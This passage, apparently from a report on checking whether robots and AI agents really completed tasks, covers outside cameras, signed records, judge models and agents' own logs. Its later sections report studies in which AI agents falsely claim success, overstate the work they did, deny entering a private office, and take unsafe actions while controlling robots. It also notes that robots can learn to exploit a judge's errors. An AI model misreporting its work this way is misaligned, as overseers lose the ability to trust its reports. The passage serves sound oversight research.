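A test can also turn a failure into a success. *High-speed electrical connector assembly by structured compliance in a finray-effect gripper* (2023) notes that some connectors may need a push-pull-push test of the cable after assembly. If the robot left the plug 3 mm short, the push may seat it. The customer then gets a good connection, but the robot's measured success rate is too high. To measure that rate accurately, an overseer should take a picture or a depth reading before touching anything, pull the cable without pushing it, and confirm afterwards that the plug is still seated.

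To guard against this kind of damage, Huang and colleagues gave their simulated door a separate fixed handle, so that pulling it would not turn the latch. Even sound block towers tended to fall when poked, and the testing program needed 7,000 examples of a good tower, compared with 110 of a locked door and one of a tightened valve.

Checking also takes time. When Murray and colleagues had their robot test every grasp and retry the bad ones, its success rate on familiar objects rose from 57% to 67%, but it picked 43.8 objects an hour instead of 45.9. The test saved time in collecting training data, because the robot didn't have to finish every pick. It labelled 158 grasps an hour with 6 human interventions, compared with 82 an hour and 24 interventions for complete picks, and 96% of the test's labels were correct.

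### Who controls the outside sensor

A second camera is not much of an outside check if the robot's supplier installed it, calibrated it and stores the video, even if the supplier is honest. The supplier's engineers may calibrate the camera against the robot's joint encoders, which can hide encoder errors. If the supplier's software deletes recordings of attempts that the robot aborted, the overseer won't count them.

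The overseer should therefore decide who mounts the sensor, who can move it, who calibrates it and against what, and where the data goes first. Ideally the data goes straight to storage that the robot's software can't write to. By contrast, *Open, Reproducible and Trustworthy Robot-Based Experiments with Virtual Labs* (2025) describes a program called RobAuditor that builds an audit trail from execution traces the robot's software sends it. The trail helps reconstruct what the robot did, and the program can run further checks on the task, but a mistake in the traces can pass into the audit.

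Nuclear inspection offers a precedent for sharing equipment with the organisation under review. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) must draw its own conclusions about nuclear material, but at some plants its inspectors share instruments with another party, such as the operator. In a presentation on these joint-use arrangements, the IAEA says it must approve and install all upgrades and software patches. The joint-use agreement should specify how the instruments will be calibrated and routinely maintained. The other party may have to wait for the data, and may never receive some of it.

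Tolk, Merkle and Aparo, in *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator*, add that IAEA staff need direct electronic and physical access to the equipment to be sure the data is authentic. These rules make it harder for the operator to repair or update an instrument it also relies on. Sharing the instrument also gives the operator a chance to learn how well it performs, and so where it might miss something.

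According to the IAEA presentation, the agency can't know whether anyone has ever tried to tamper with its data or equipment unless it has adequate safeguards against tampering. Likewise, the absence of known tampering with a robot supplier's camera is reassuring only if the overseer could have detected tampering. These sources explain how the agency protects its data but don't measure how often the protection works, so they are better evidence for how to design an arrangement than for its success rate.

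An overseer and a robot supplier could share a camera on similar terms. The overseer would hold the administrator password, install the updates and receive the video first. The supplier would get a copy to help with debugging. If the supplier moved the camera, the overseer would recalibrate it before using it to check any more tasks.

### What signed and time-stamped records prove

A camera can sign its files to make later changes detectable. It uses a secret key to compute a signature from a file's contents, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Changing a single pixel makes the check fail. A valid signature therefore proves that something with access to the secret key signed exactly this file. If the robot's computer also has the key, the robot's software could have signed it.

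The signature does not prove that the camera was pointing at the right socket, that its calibration was correct, that the plug was fully seated or that the recording is complete. A signed video of the Cruise collision that ended at the moment of impact would have passed the check but left out the dragging. To expose gaps, the camera can number its files and include in each one a fingerprint of the file before it. The overseer can then detect a file missing from the middle of the sequence, but also needs a regular file count from the camera to detect that the latest files are missing.

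A time stamp is only as reliable as the clock that produced it. An outside time-stamping service can prove that a file existed by a certain time, but someone could submit an old video today and get a new stamp. The overseer can rule this out by showing the camera an unpredictable number just before the attempt. A video that includes the number must have been recorded after the number was generated and before the file was stamped.

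Even careful scientists can record the wrong time for years. Scientists using OPERA, a particle detector at Italy's Gran Sasso laboratory, reported that neutrinos had travelled faster than light. *Time-Shift in the OPERA set-up* (2012) compared OPERA's clock with that of LVD, another detector in the same laboratory, using 306 particles called muons that had crossed both. The muons took an average of 616 nanoseconds to travel between the detectors. Individual times varied by about 74 nanoseconds, but with 306 of them, the standard error of the average was only about 4 nanoseconds. The comparison showed that from August 2008 to December 2011, OPERA's times were off by about as much as the neutrinos' apparent lead over light.

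The connector's overseer can make the same comparison using a lamp that flashes at random intervals in view of both the robot's camera and the outside camera.

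## Judging success from video

An outside camera can produce thousands of recordings of a busy robot, and many developers now have a **judge model** review them. This is a vision-language model that is given the instruction and images of an attempt, and judges whether the task succeeded. Judge models can miss even failures that are visible in the images, and how often they do depends heavily on the task, the camera and the robot.

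### From instruction to verdict

*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) describes an open judge model. The software takes ten frames at equal intervals from the main camera's video and, if there are other cameras, adds the last frame from each. The prompt contains the instruction, such as "push the connector fully into the socket", an explanation of the order of the frames, and the requirement that the robot must have completed the instruction by the end of the attempt.

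The model then computes a score for each of two possible answers, z₁ for "true" and z₀ for "false". Apart from two tiny constants, the probability of success is:

P(success) = exp(z₁/T) / (exp(z₀/T) + exp(z₁/T))

Chen set the constant T to 0.9 using separate recordings, so that the probabilities would better match how often attempts succeeded. If z₁ is 1.8 higher than z₀, the probability of success is 88%. An attempt counts as a success if this probability is above 50%. Some other judge models write out their reasoning before answering yes or no, and others give a progress score from 1 to 5.

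The choice of frames limits what the model can detect. In a 30-second attempt, ten frames are more than three seconds apart, so the model can miss brief events. Using only the last frame is worse. On unfamiliar robots, RoboJev gave a random success a higher probability than a random failure 89% of the time with its usual frames, but only 78% with only the last frame. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) describes using ten frames from the whole video and six more from its second half, where the outcome is more likely to be visible.

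The judge model also needs a success criterion. Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, found that a model given only the instruction may invent requirements, such as closing a cabinet door that was already open. In their system, the model first writes the conditions for success, using the instruction, pictures of the initial scene and the object, and a generated picture of the goal. It receives images of the outcome only after that. On 6,500 simulated household attempts, writing the conditions first raised a small model's agreement with human labels from 82.5% to 96.8%. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, reached 86.1% without the written conditions. An overseer who already has a written criterion for the connector can put it in the judge's prompt.

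### What developers use the verdicts for

Lyu and colleagues used their judge to evaluate four robot control programs. It gave much lower success rates than the simulator's own checks and ranked the programs in a different order. In a blind review of the cases where the two disagreed, people agreed with the judge 95% of the time.

Developers also use verdicts to filter and label training data. Chen labelled 10,216 public recordings this way, keeping only those on which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol confidently agreed. Chen warns that this filter may leave in errors that the models share.

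Judgments from video can also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trained a real robot arm on two tasks with rewards from different judges, then ran 20 trials of each task.

| Source of reward | Moved a toy monkey onto a towel | Opened a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
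| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The robot learned most from a person's verdicts. Wrong rewards slow learning, and a robot can also learn to exploit a judge's mistakes.

A robot can also use a verdict to decide whether to try again. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three real tasks, with up to three retries. Without a judge, the robot succeeded in 34 of 60 normal attempts and in 9 of 60 attempts in which a person moved or swapped the objects. With Guardian, a judge model trained on robot failures, it succeeded in 44 of the normal attempts and 38 of the disturbed ones. With the same model before that training, it succeeded in 25 of the disturbed attempts but only 28 of the normal ones, fewer than with no judge. A poor judge can therefore lower the success rate of a robot that was doing reasonably well, probably because it triggers retries after successes.

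### FailBench

In September 2026, Navasardyan and colleagues published the broadest of these tests, FailBench. It contains 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 using real robots and 2 using simulators. The labels, 1,176 failures and 1,021 successes, come from the original sources. Three quarters of the failures happened naturally, which matters because a staged failure can leave clues that a judge model learns to recognise. The researchers inspected about a quarter of the attempts and replaced any with wrong or ambiguous labels.

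They tested 13 judge models, which they call detectors. The table shows six of them. Scores are balanced accuracy, on which guessing gives 0.50.

| Judge model | Trained to detect robot failures? | Mean across sources | Contact-heavy assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | No | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B | No | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Guardian | Yes | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| RoboReward 8B | Yes | 0.62 | 0.50 |
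| RoboFAC-7B | Yes | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The best model was wrong about one time in four. No model scored above 0.60 in the assembly column, which is the most relevant to the connector. The models did much better when the outcome depended on which object had moved, and Gemma reached 0.95 on one set of tabletop tasks.

Surprisingly, all five specialised models scored below the general-purpose models they were built from, although two of the gaps were negligible. Guardian scored 0.627 and its base model 0.629. But Guardian's average includes two sources from its own developers, and without them it scored 0.596 and its base model 0.639. Training on one collection of failures seems to have taught these models more about that collection than about failure in general.

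A published accuracy score can mislead when most of the test recordings are failures. The RoboFAC paper reports 80.6% accuracy on real recordings, but 79.7% of those recordings were failures, so a program that always answered "failure" would have scored almost as well. In FailBench's sample from the same source, RoboFAC caught all 30 failures but recognised only 2 of 30 successes. Its balanced accuracy, the average of those two rates, was about 53%.

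### A bias towards success

Navasardyan and colleagues also read the reasoning Gemma produced before its verdicts. When the evidence was ambiguous, the model tended to answer "success" unless it found proof of failure. In one case, its reasoning left open whether a toy was in a drawer or just at the drawer, but its verdict was still "success". In another, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl. The apple is missing from every later frame, but the model's reasoning describes it as clearly visible inside the bowl.

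The researchers had no fixed protocol for choosing which errors to read, and they read only Gemma's reasoning, so this doesn't establish how common the bias is. The reasoning averaged 1,868 characters for wrong verdicts and 1,464 for right ones, so the errors did not come from unusually short reasoning. But difficult recordings probably lead to longer reasoning, so the comparison can't show whether more reasoning would help on a given recording.

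Lee and colleagues give similar examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model that Google DeepMind trained on robot data. The model gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the robot failed to grip a drawer handle and the drawer stayed closed. When the researchers asked for a description of the video, the model wrote that the gripper had closed around the handle and dragged the box. In another attempt the robot opened the drawer, but the model gave it 2 out of 5. Its description ended with the gripper in front of the handle, before the drawer opened. The model also gave full marks to a robot that was still holding the toy monkey above the towel, which is much the same mistake that people made about the hovering robot hand in 2017.

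To find out where such errors begin, Pacaud and colleagues had an annotator read Guardian's reasoning for 300 attempts. In 68% to 93% of the wrong verdicts, depending on the source, the first mistake was in the description of the images. The rest came from faulty reasoning about an accurate description. Guardian judged 91% of successes correctly but only 76% of failures. It caught 96% of failures in which nothing had changed, but only 61% of those in which the right object ended up in the wrong place or state, as when a plug stops short.

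Some judge models lean towards reporting failure. RoboFAC does so heavily, and GPT-5 missed a third of real successes in a test described below. The direction of the bias has to be measured for each model and prompt.

### Cropping and voting

A seated plug and a loose one may differ by only a few dozen pixels in a picture of the whole workbench. Navasardyan and colleagues therefore had a model look at four frames and the instruction, then draw a rectangle around the area that would show whether the task had succeeded. Software cropped the fixed cameras' images to that rectangle before the judge model received them.

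With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, cropping raised mean balanced accuracy by 2.3 points, to 0.797. It corrected 223 wrong verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. Accuracy rose by 10.7 points on one simulated source where the important objects were small, but fell by more than 4 points on two other sources. On contact-heavy assembly, accuracy rose only from 0.567 to 0.591. In a test with Gemma as the judge, blacking out everything outside the rectangle worked almost as well as cropping, and enlarging the crop didn't help further. Cropping can't add detail that the camera didn't record, and these results suggest that it helps by removing distractions.

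Another idea is to combine several judge models. For each pair of models, the researchers divided the number of attempts that both got wrong by the number that at least one got wrong. The average was 0.28, which suggests that the models often make different mistakes. But two models can share some errors by chance. If each is independently wrong a quarter of the time, the expected overlap is:

0.25² / (0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25²) ≈ 0.14

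Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma each had about that error rate, and their overlap was 0.27, nearly twice as high. Some recordings are evidently difficult for both models.

This helps explain why voting helped so little. A majority vote among the three best models scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best model alone, at about three times the cost. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have scored about 0.82. On contact-heavy assembly, it scored only 0.55.

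Agreement between judge models is also a poor way to choose them. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* chose two models as judges because they agreed with each other more than the alternatives did. In FailBench, the two models with the most similar errors (0.82) both answered "failure" to almost everything.

### How RoboJev reached 95%

A month after FailBench, Chen reported that RoboJev had a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on 268 recordings of the SO-101, a low-cost robot arm. This is much higher than FailBench's best score of 77%, but the two tests measure different things.

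RoboJev had trained on other recordings of the same type of arm, some from the same physical setup. Chen kept whole recording sessions and two entire tasks out of the training data. RoboJev scored 92.5% on those two tasks. It scored only 78.2%, close to FailBench's best result, on 459 recordings from eight combinations of laboratory, robot and camera that were absent from its robot training. The model it was built from scored 79.4% on the same images, so the extra training gave no measurable advantage on unfamiliar setups.

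Training doesn't explain the whole difference, because newer general-purpose models also did well on the SO-101. They received only four frames each, so the comparison with RoboJev is uneven.

| Judge model | SO-101 (268 recordings) | Unfamiliar setups (459 recordings) |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% |

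FailBench includes SO-101 recordings from the same public collection, and its best model scored 0.78 on them. Some of the improvement since then may come from better models, and some from differences in the recordings. FailBench used only the most successful of the seven control programs in that collection, while Chen's test covered all seven. Weaker programs probably fail in ways that are easier to spot, such as never reaching the object.

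The newer models' results on unfamiliar setups suggest that they haven't solved the general problem of judging success from video. FailBench did not test GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5, so their accuracy on its contact-heavy assembly recordings is unknown. The high agreement in *PROVE* comes from simulated household tasks, so it doesn't establish how accurate they would be on those recordings.

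RoboJev's probabilities also became less reliable on unfamiliar setups. The average gap between its probability and the actual success rate grew from 3 percentage points on the SO-101 to 15, and its probabilities were often too low. A threshold that works on one robot may therefore reject many successes on another. Chen adds that the developer had examined the test recordings while building the model, which may make all of its scores somewhat optimistic.

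### What each camera hides

A fixed camera shows the whole scene, but the socket may cover only a few pixels. A wrist camera gets much closer, but it may point elsewhere once the robot backs away. Chen notes that the object or its target is often out of view in wrist-camera videos. The robot's arm or fingers can also block either camera's view.

A wrist camera also moves with whatever the gripper holds. The toy monkey would appear in nearly the same part of the picture whether it was resting on the towel or hanging above it, and only the background would show its height. A fixed camera at table level would directly show any gap between the monkey and the towel.

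In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) told their judge model not to infer success from the wrist view, for a reason specific to generated video. Their robots acted inside a video generator, which predicted what three cameras would show after each movement. Most of its visible errors appeared in the wrist view, where the picture changes fastest, and objects sometimes vanished. The prompt told the judge to measure progress from the two fixed views and to use the wrist view only to detect such errors.

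To test the rule, they compared their ranking of eight control programs with the ranking from *RoboArena* (2025), in which people compared programs on real robots. The rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.970 with the rule and 0.862 when the wrist view also counted towards success. With only eight programs, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.976, so the difference amounts to a few changes in order.

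Real wrist-camera video has no generator errors that make objects vanish, so the rule should be tested before it is reused there. For the connector, a wrist image taken just after the gripper lets go might be the best view available.

Judge models usually do better with several views than with one, if each view is supplied as a separate image. Pacaud and colleagues measured 72% accuracy on completed actions with one view, 74% with several views combined into a single grid, and 83% with the views supplied separately. They attribute the grid's lower accuracy to visual clutter.

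Extra views don't help if the model ignores a conflict between them. In one FailBench recording, a gripper never closed on a bunch of grapes. From one camera the grapes appeared to be between its jaws, but two other cameras showed them still on the table. Gemma received all three views and answered "success". An overseer could ask the model for a separate verdict on each view and have a person review any conflict.

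### People watching the same recordings

A person watching a recording lacks the same information as a judge model. The person who labelled 200 public robot recordings for Chen's test couldn't tell the outcome in 65 of them. RoboJev's 93.3% accuracy on public recordings was measured only on the other 135. An overseer whose videos are equally unclear would need to answer "can't tell", instead of success or failure, for about a third of them.

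People also disagree with one another. For *RoboGaze* (2026), a benchmark for models that generate robot video, annotators reviewed each of 914 clips twice and marked any failures. Their agreement on whether a clip contained a failure was 0.74 on Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If half the clips contained failures, chance agreement would be 50% and a kappa of 0.74 would mean that the reviewers agreed on 87% of clips. Kappa fell from 0.77 for clips of up to 15 seconds to 0.63 for clips longer than 80 seconds, where reviewers have more to miss.

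People also sometimes disagree about which of two attempts is better. In *R2S-Eval* (2026), three annotators each compared 200 pairs of videos from a simulator and 200 pairs from simulated copies of real scenes, without knowing which control program was in which video. All three chose the same video in 78.5% of the first set and 80.0% of the second. If they had chosen at random, they would have all agreed on about 25% of the pairs.

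These figures don't give an error rate, because reviewers can agree and still be wrong.

Chen estimates that RoboJev takes about a quarter of a second per recording and costs $0.19 per 1,000 recordings, excluding the cost of handling the video. Human review of the same 1,000 would cost about $167, assuming 30 seconds per recording and a wage of $20 an hour. It may therefore make sense for people to review only a random sample of recordings, plus any that a judge model scores with low confidence.

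Human review also needs protection against bias. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) reports giving reviewers a quiz of ten video pairs and accepting those who got at least eight right. The pairs had obvious answers, so the quiz screened out careless reviewers but couldn't show who was good at difficult cases. Lee and colleagues had a person approve every label in their test set, but reviewers also saw the proposed label and an explanation written by GPT-5 mini. This may have influenced the reviewers, and it may have favoured GPT-5 mini, which came second among the 22 models tested.

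*RoboArena* uses double-blind comparisons to reduce this kind of influence. An evaluator runs two control programs one after the other in matched scenes, without knowing which is which, and records a preference. A famous developer's program therefore gets no benefit from its reputation, and a difficult scene affects both programs. According to *RoboColosseum* (2026), evaluators at seven institutions made 612 such comparisons, and the resulting ranking was closer to an exhaustive reference ranking than rankings from the usual single-site tests were.

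Blinding doesn't help evaluators detect what they can't perceive. Preferences between attempts don't measure the success rate, because an evaluator can prefer one of two failed attempts. An overseer who needs to know whether each connector works should keep the blinding but ask evaluators whether each attempt met the success criterion.

### Testing a judge on one's own robot

*OSCAR* (2026) tested GPT-5 on 100 recordings of real robots from *RoboArena*, half of them successes, giving it the instruction and 32 frames from each. Its verdict matched the human label in 78 cases. It rejected 45 of the 50 failures but recognised only 33 of the 50 successes, so it would underestimate a good robot's success rate. Since *RoboArena*'s evaluators had worked with the physical robots, some of the mismatches may reflect details that the video didn't show.

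For the connector, the overseer should establish the true outcomes with an electrical test and by opening the housings. Labels from a second viewing of the video would miss whatever the camera missed. The recordings should come from the overseer's own robot, camera and lighting, and include ordinary and deliberate failures. If the overseer uses some recordings to adjust the prompt, the frames or the threshold, it should use different ones for the final test.

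An evaluation should report results separately for successes and failures, and also for each kind of failure. A judge model might catch every dropped plug and miss every loose one, and a single average would hide this. Small samples also leave a lot of uncertainty. GPT-5's 45 out of 50 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 79% to 96%. If a judge rejects all of 20 randomly chosen failures, the overseer can be 95% confident only that the judge accepts fewer than 14% of such failures. To bring that limit below 5%, the judge would have to reject all of 59 randomly chosen failures.

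A few easy checks can expose a judge that isn't using the evidence. The overseer can replace the final frames of a successful attempt with the opening ones, or pair the recording with the wrong instruction. Either change should turn the verdict to failure. Rewording the correct instruction shouldn't change the verdict, but Chen lists sensitivity to wording as a known weakness of such models and did not test RoboJev for it.

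The test needs repeating after any change to the camera position, gripper, connector type or version of the judge model. Gemini 3 Flash's balanced accuracy on FailBench ranged from 0.60 to 0.90 depending on where the recordings came from.

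## Relying on the agent's own report and logs

When video doesn't show whether a plug is seated, an overseer has good reason to ask for the robot's own sensor readings, which may include a change at its touch sensor when the plug slipped. But these readings come from the machine under review, and its software has usually selected and summarised them several times before a person reads them.

### From sensor readings to a written report

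The agent's evidence has four layers. The **raw sensor data** are the readings as the sensors delivered them. The agent computes its **state estimate** from those readings. The **event log** lists commands, results and status flags. The **written report** is the text or yes-or-no claim that the agent gives when it stops.

The table below shows one failed insertion at all four layers. The fingers advance 12 mm, the full depth of the socket, but the plug slides back 3 mm in the grip.

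| Layer | Content for the slipped plug | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | Finger travel of 12 mm, touch readings that indicate a 3 mm slip | Anything the sensors can't measure, and anything between readings |
| State estimate | Plug depth of 12 mm | The slip, because the estimate doesn't use the touch sensor |
| Event log | "Insertion complete", with a time | The depth, its uncertainty and the assumption that the plug didn't slip |
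| Written report | "The connector is fully seated" | Any sign that the claim comes from a status flag |

An overseer with the raw data can subtract the slip from the finger travel and find that the plug is 3 mm short. From the state estimate onwards, the records are the same as for a successful insertion, so an overseer who has only those records cannot detect the failure.

A language model that writes the report can also add claims that none of the other layers support. One reason is that it may no longer have the evidence that would contradict them. The standard control software in *CodeActionBench* sends the model images from only the two most recent rounds of observation, although the model can ask for older ones. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) gave models that controlled a robot the camera frames from only their last three turns and did not return their earlier reasoning to them.

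Robot developers can design logs that preserve more of the chain from sensing to action. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) proposes a log that lists the sensors that detected each object, links each inference to the observations behind it, and records the alternatives to each action and the reason for the choice. In one example, a warehouse robot stops for a worker 1.5 m away. The log records the distance, a collision risk of 0.70, and that the robot would have slowed down instead if the worker had been at least 2 m away.

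Temel simulated 500 decisions and found that 98.6% of the factors behind them led back to a sensor reading. That figure depends heavily on the faults Temel chose to simulate, such as a 3% chance per object of a corrupted evidence link and a 2% chance that the software failed to record a link between an observation and an inference. The score also measures whether the links exist, not whether the conclusion is right. A log of the slipped plug could correctly trace the 12 mm depth to the joint encoders and still be wrong about the plug.

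Storage is another constraint. At ten decisions a second and 2–5 KB each, one robot produces 1.7–4.2 GB a day. Temel estimates that 100,000 robots would need more than 30 petabytes for six months of records, the period the paper takes from the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Temel proposes keeping full detail for 24 hours, then complete records for flagged decisions and only summaries for routine ones. This would work poorly for finding false successes, because the robot would not normally flag an attempt it had recorded as successful. By the time a customer returns a faulty connector, the overseer might have only a summary of an apparently normal insertion. Keeping the full data for a random sample of unflagged attempts would reduce this problem.

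### How often a robot's success claim is wrong

*CodeActionBench* measured false success claims by letting language models control a simulated two-armed robot. Each configuration (a model plus the software that runs it) made 75 attempts, three at each of 25 tasks. The agent received colour images, contact feedback and the robot's position. When it finished or could not continue, it was supposed to call a function that recorded a written report and a yes-or-no success claim. A separate program then checked the outcome. The agent never saw the result of this check, so it had to judge for itself whether it had succeeded.

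| | GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | Claude Opus 5, standard software | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 20 | 38 | 41 |
| Failed, but agent claimed success | 3 (15.0%) | 13 (34.2%) | 11 (26.8%) |
| Failed, and agent reported failure | 14 (70.0%) | 14 (36.8%) | 12 (29.3%) |
| Failed, with no claim | 3 (15.0%) | 11 (28.9%) | 18 (43.9%) |
| Success claims that were true | 54 of 57 (95%) | 36 of 49 (73%) | 30 of 41 (73%) |

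The bottom row matters most to an overseer who reads only the reports. About a quarter of Opus's success claims were wrong. That share would probably be higher on harder tasks, where there are more failures to misreport and fewer real successes.

When Opus failed a task and made a claim about the outcome, it claimed success 48% of the time with both Claude Code (11 of 23 attempts) and the standard software (13 of 27). It appears to make fewer false claims with Claude Code because it more often made no claim. Every missing claim in the table came from an attempt that ran out of time or tool calls. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, made no claim in 70 of its 75 attempts, so an overseer should count missing reports separately from admissions of failure.

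Astra did better, but 3 out of 20 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 36%. The true uncertainty is larger because repeated attempts at the same task aren't fully independent. The rate can be much higher elsewhere, as it was for both agents in *RUIBench*.

Some of these false claims may occur because the agent and the checker used different criteria for success. The agents' instructions gave the goal of each task but not the checker's thresholds. An agent could put an object slightly outside the permitted area, see that it was roughly where the instruction asked for it, and reasonably claim success. For the connector, the overseer can avoid this by giving the robot the written criterion, including the 2 mm tolerance and the three-second wait.

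### Agents that finish but never report it

A robot can also complete a task and fail to recognise it. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called VIGIL to separate this error from failure to complete the task. They tested 20 models on 1,000 episodes in simulated houses. The agent received one first-person image at each step, with no signal that an action had worked, and had to end the episode with a report such as "success", "open" or "off".

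Each episode has two scores. W is 1 if the house is in the required state at the end, and B is 1 if the agent has also submitted a correct report. The average of W − B is therefore the share of episodes in which the agent reached the goal but did not report it correctly.

Two models that completed tasks at almost the same rate differed widely in how often they also reported correctly. Doubao-Seed-1.8 reached the goal in 40.4% of episodes and InternVL3.5-38B in 39.9%, but Doubao both reached the goal and submitted a correct report in 37.1% of episodes, compared with only 17.4% for InternVL. In the simplest task, clicking on a visible object, InternVL reached the goal in 79.2% of episodes but did so with a correct report in only 16.0%. Across the benchmark, it often used up its remaining steps without submitting a report.

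GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the opposite tendency. They often submitted reports that the state of the house did not support, yet their W − B gaps were only 4.5 and 4.1 points. These errors don't always widen the gap. An agent that ended every manipulation task by reporting "success" would have no gap, because its report would be right whenever it had reached the goal, but it would also report every failure as a success. Chen and colleagues therefore count false reports separately.

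In one VIGIL experiment, agents received feedback on whether their actions had worked, much as a physical robot might through body sensing. The agents generally completed more tasks, but the reports improved only for models whose reports already tended to reflect the state of the house. A lack of feedback therefore doesn't explain all the reporting failures. Most of the models in VIGIL are older than those in *CodeActionBench*, so their error rates may not apply to current models.

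An agent that doesn't recognise that the connector is already plugged in may keep pushing and damage the socket. If the attempt ends without a report, the overseer should check the plug before recording a failure.

### What models answer in text and what they do as robots

Asking a model how it would behave takes much less work than putting it in control of a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, compared the two. It tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first as written hypotheticals and then with the model controlling a simulated robot.

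The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in the written version. As robot controllers, they often misunderstood their surroundings and behaved much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. In another scenario, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs, despite knowing or suspecting that it had.

In some of the 62 runs the agent knew it had entered the office, and in others it only suspected it had. An agent that only suspects it entered should report its uncertainty, so a flat denial is misleading. The denial is a more serious false statement if the agent knows it entered.

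Bhamidipaty and colleagues warn that they designed the experiments to bring out failures, so the results aren't real-world rates. The statistical uncertainty in 62 out of 100 is about nine percentage points either way, but the choice of scenario matters much more. Still, the result shows that a model can be honest in a written hypothetical and make false denials when it controls a robot in the same situation.

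Alt found a similar gap in unsafe actions, but not for every model. Each of the eleven tasks combined an ordinary instruction with a danger in the scene, such as a request to put away a knife when the only free space was a child's toy box. Across six models, the share of episodes with an unsafe action rose from 14% in chat to 47% with a simulated robot arm. The increase came from three models with publicly available weights. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for instance, went from 2% to 80%. The three closed models, including Claude Fable 5.2, had no measurable increase as a group.

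The two studies may differ partly because of what the models had to perceive. Alt included information about the danger in the model's input in every version of a task, sometimes as a written label or laboratory record. Bhamidipaty and colleagues attribute much of the bad behaviour they observed to a poor understanding of the environment. A model that acts safely when a record identifies the hazard might still miss it in a camera image. This explanation is tentative because the studies also used different scenarios and different versions of Claude.

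One of Alt's tasks resembles a situation in which a robot needs to report its own accident. The robot knocks over a bacterial culture, and a person then asks it to move a tube that is standing in the spill. The safe response is to stop and tell someone. In the simulator, models moved the tube in 39 of the 40 episodes in which the spill occurred, including any in which the model first declined but moved it when the person insisted.

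An overseer who wants to know whether the model controlling a robot will report its mistakes should test it while it is controlling the robot. If the overseer instead asks the model in a chat window whether it would report a dropped plug, the answer could be much too favourable.

### What software agents claim when a program can check

Researchers can study false reports more easily in software, because a program can query the true state. If an agent claims to have issued a refund, the program can check whether the refund is in the database.

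In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) used records from AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for email, payments, shopping and similar tasks. The agents could write "success" or "fail" in a status field before stopping, and a program compared the apps' data with what the task required. Among 1,879 failed attempts with an explicit status, the agents had written "success" in 1,425, or 75.8%.

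Advani's 75.8% excludes attempts with no status. Including them would have lowered the percentage. It also excludes agent designs that wrote "success" every time they finished, whatever the outcome. The models were old, with GPT-4o among the newest, so the figure is not an estimate for current agents.

Advani also studied newer models on tau2-bench, in which agents handle customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The agents falsely claimed to have completed the customer's request in 45% of failed airline cases and 47% of failed shop cases, but only 3% of failed telecom cases. In the telecom tasks, a simulated customer could check the state independently, which may have discouraged false claims or exposed them before the conversation ended. The tasks differed in other ways too, and Advani cautions that establishing the cause would take more settings of this kind.

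The percentages also varied by model, from 13% to 79% of failures. The highest was for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model whose written reasoning tended to justify the claim of completion instead of checking it.

A second language model did not reliably find these errors. Advani had five models read transcripts from tau2-bench and judge whether the agent had completed the task. Given a random false success and a random real one, even the best combination of model and prompt rated the false one as more suspicious at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Transcripts with confident phrases such as "has been successfully updated" scored 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completion, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not the agent had succeeded. Neither removing the closing message nor providing the full task specification raised any judge above 65%.

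A simple program that looked for word patterns did better than the judges, scoring 83% on tasks absent from its training. Unlike the judges, it had been trained on attempts with known outcomes. An overseer could use a similar program to choose which reports to investigate first, but would need to retrain it for robots, whose reports use different words.

Advani's separate test of judges on AppWorld is less informative. The judges scored 54%, and Advani found that they treated long action sequences as a sign of success. However, all 200 attempts were failures, half with a false claim of success and half with an honest report. A judge that correctly marked all 200 as incomplete would have scored about 50% at telling the two groups apart.

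### Claims about work the agent did not do

The agents in Advani's study made false claims about outcomes. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) examined agents' claims about the work they had done. The researchers asked agents to review sets of files, such as a company's code or a collection of mathematical proofs, and to describe what they had covered. The files were small enough for every model to hold them all in memory at once.

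Each agent's record of tool calls showed which files it had read. The test was lenient, because a single line unique to a file was enough to count it as read. Even so, the agents left at least one required file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). In 622 of those runs (80.4%), the final report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention that the review was incomplete.

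The table gives the results for four of the twelve models, with 100 runs each.

| Model | Read from every file | Admitted the gap | Left the gap out | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
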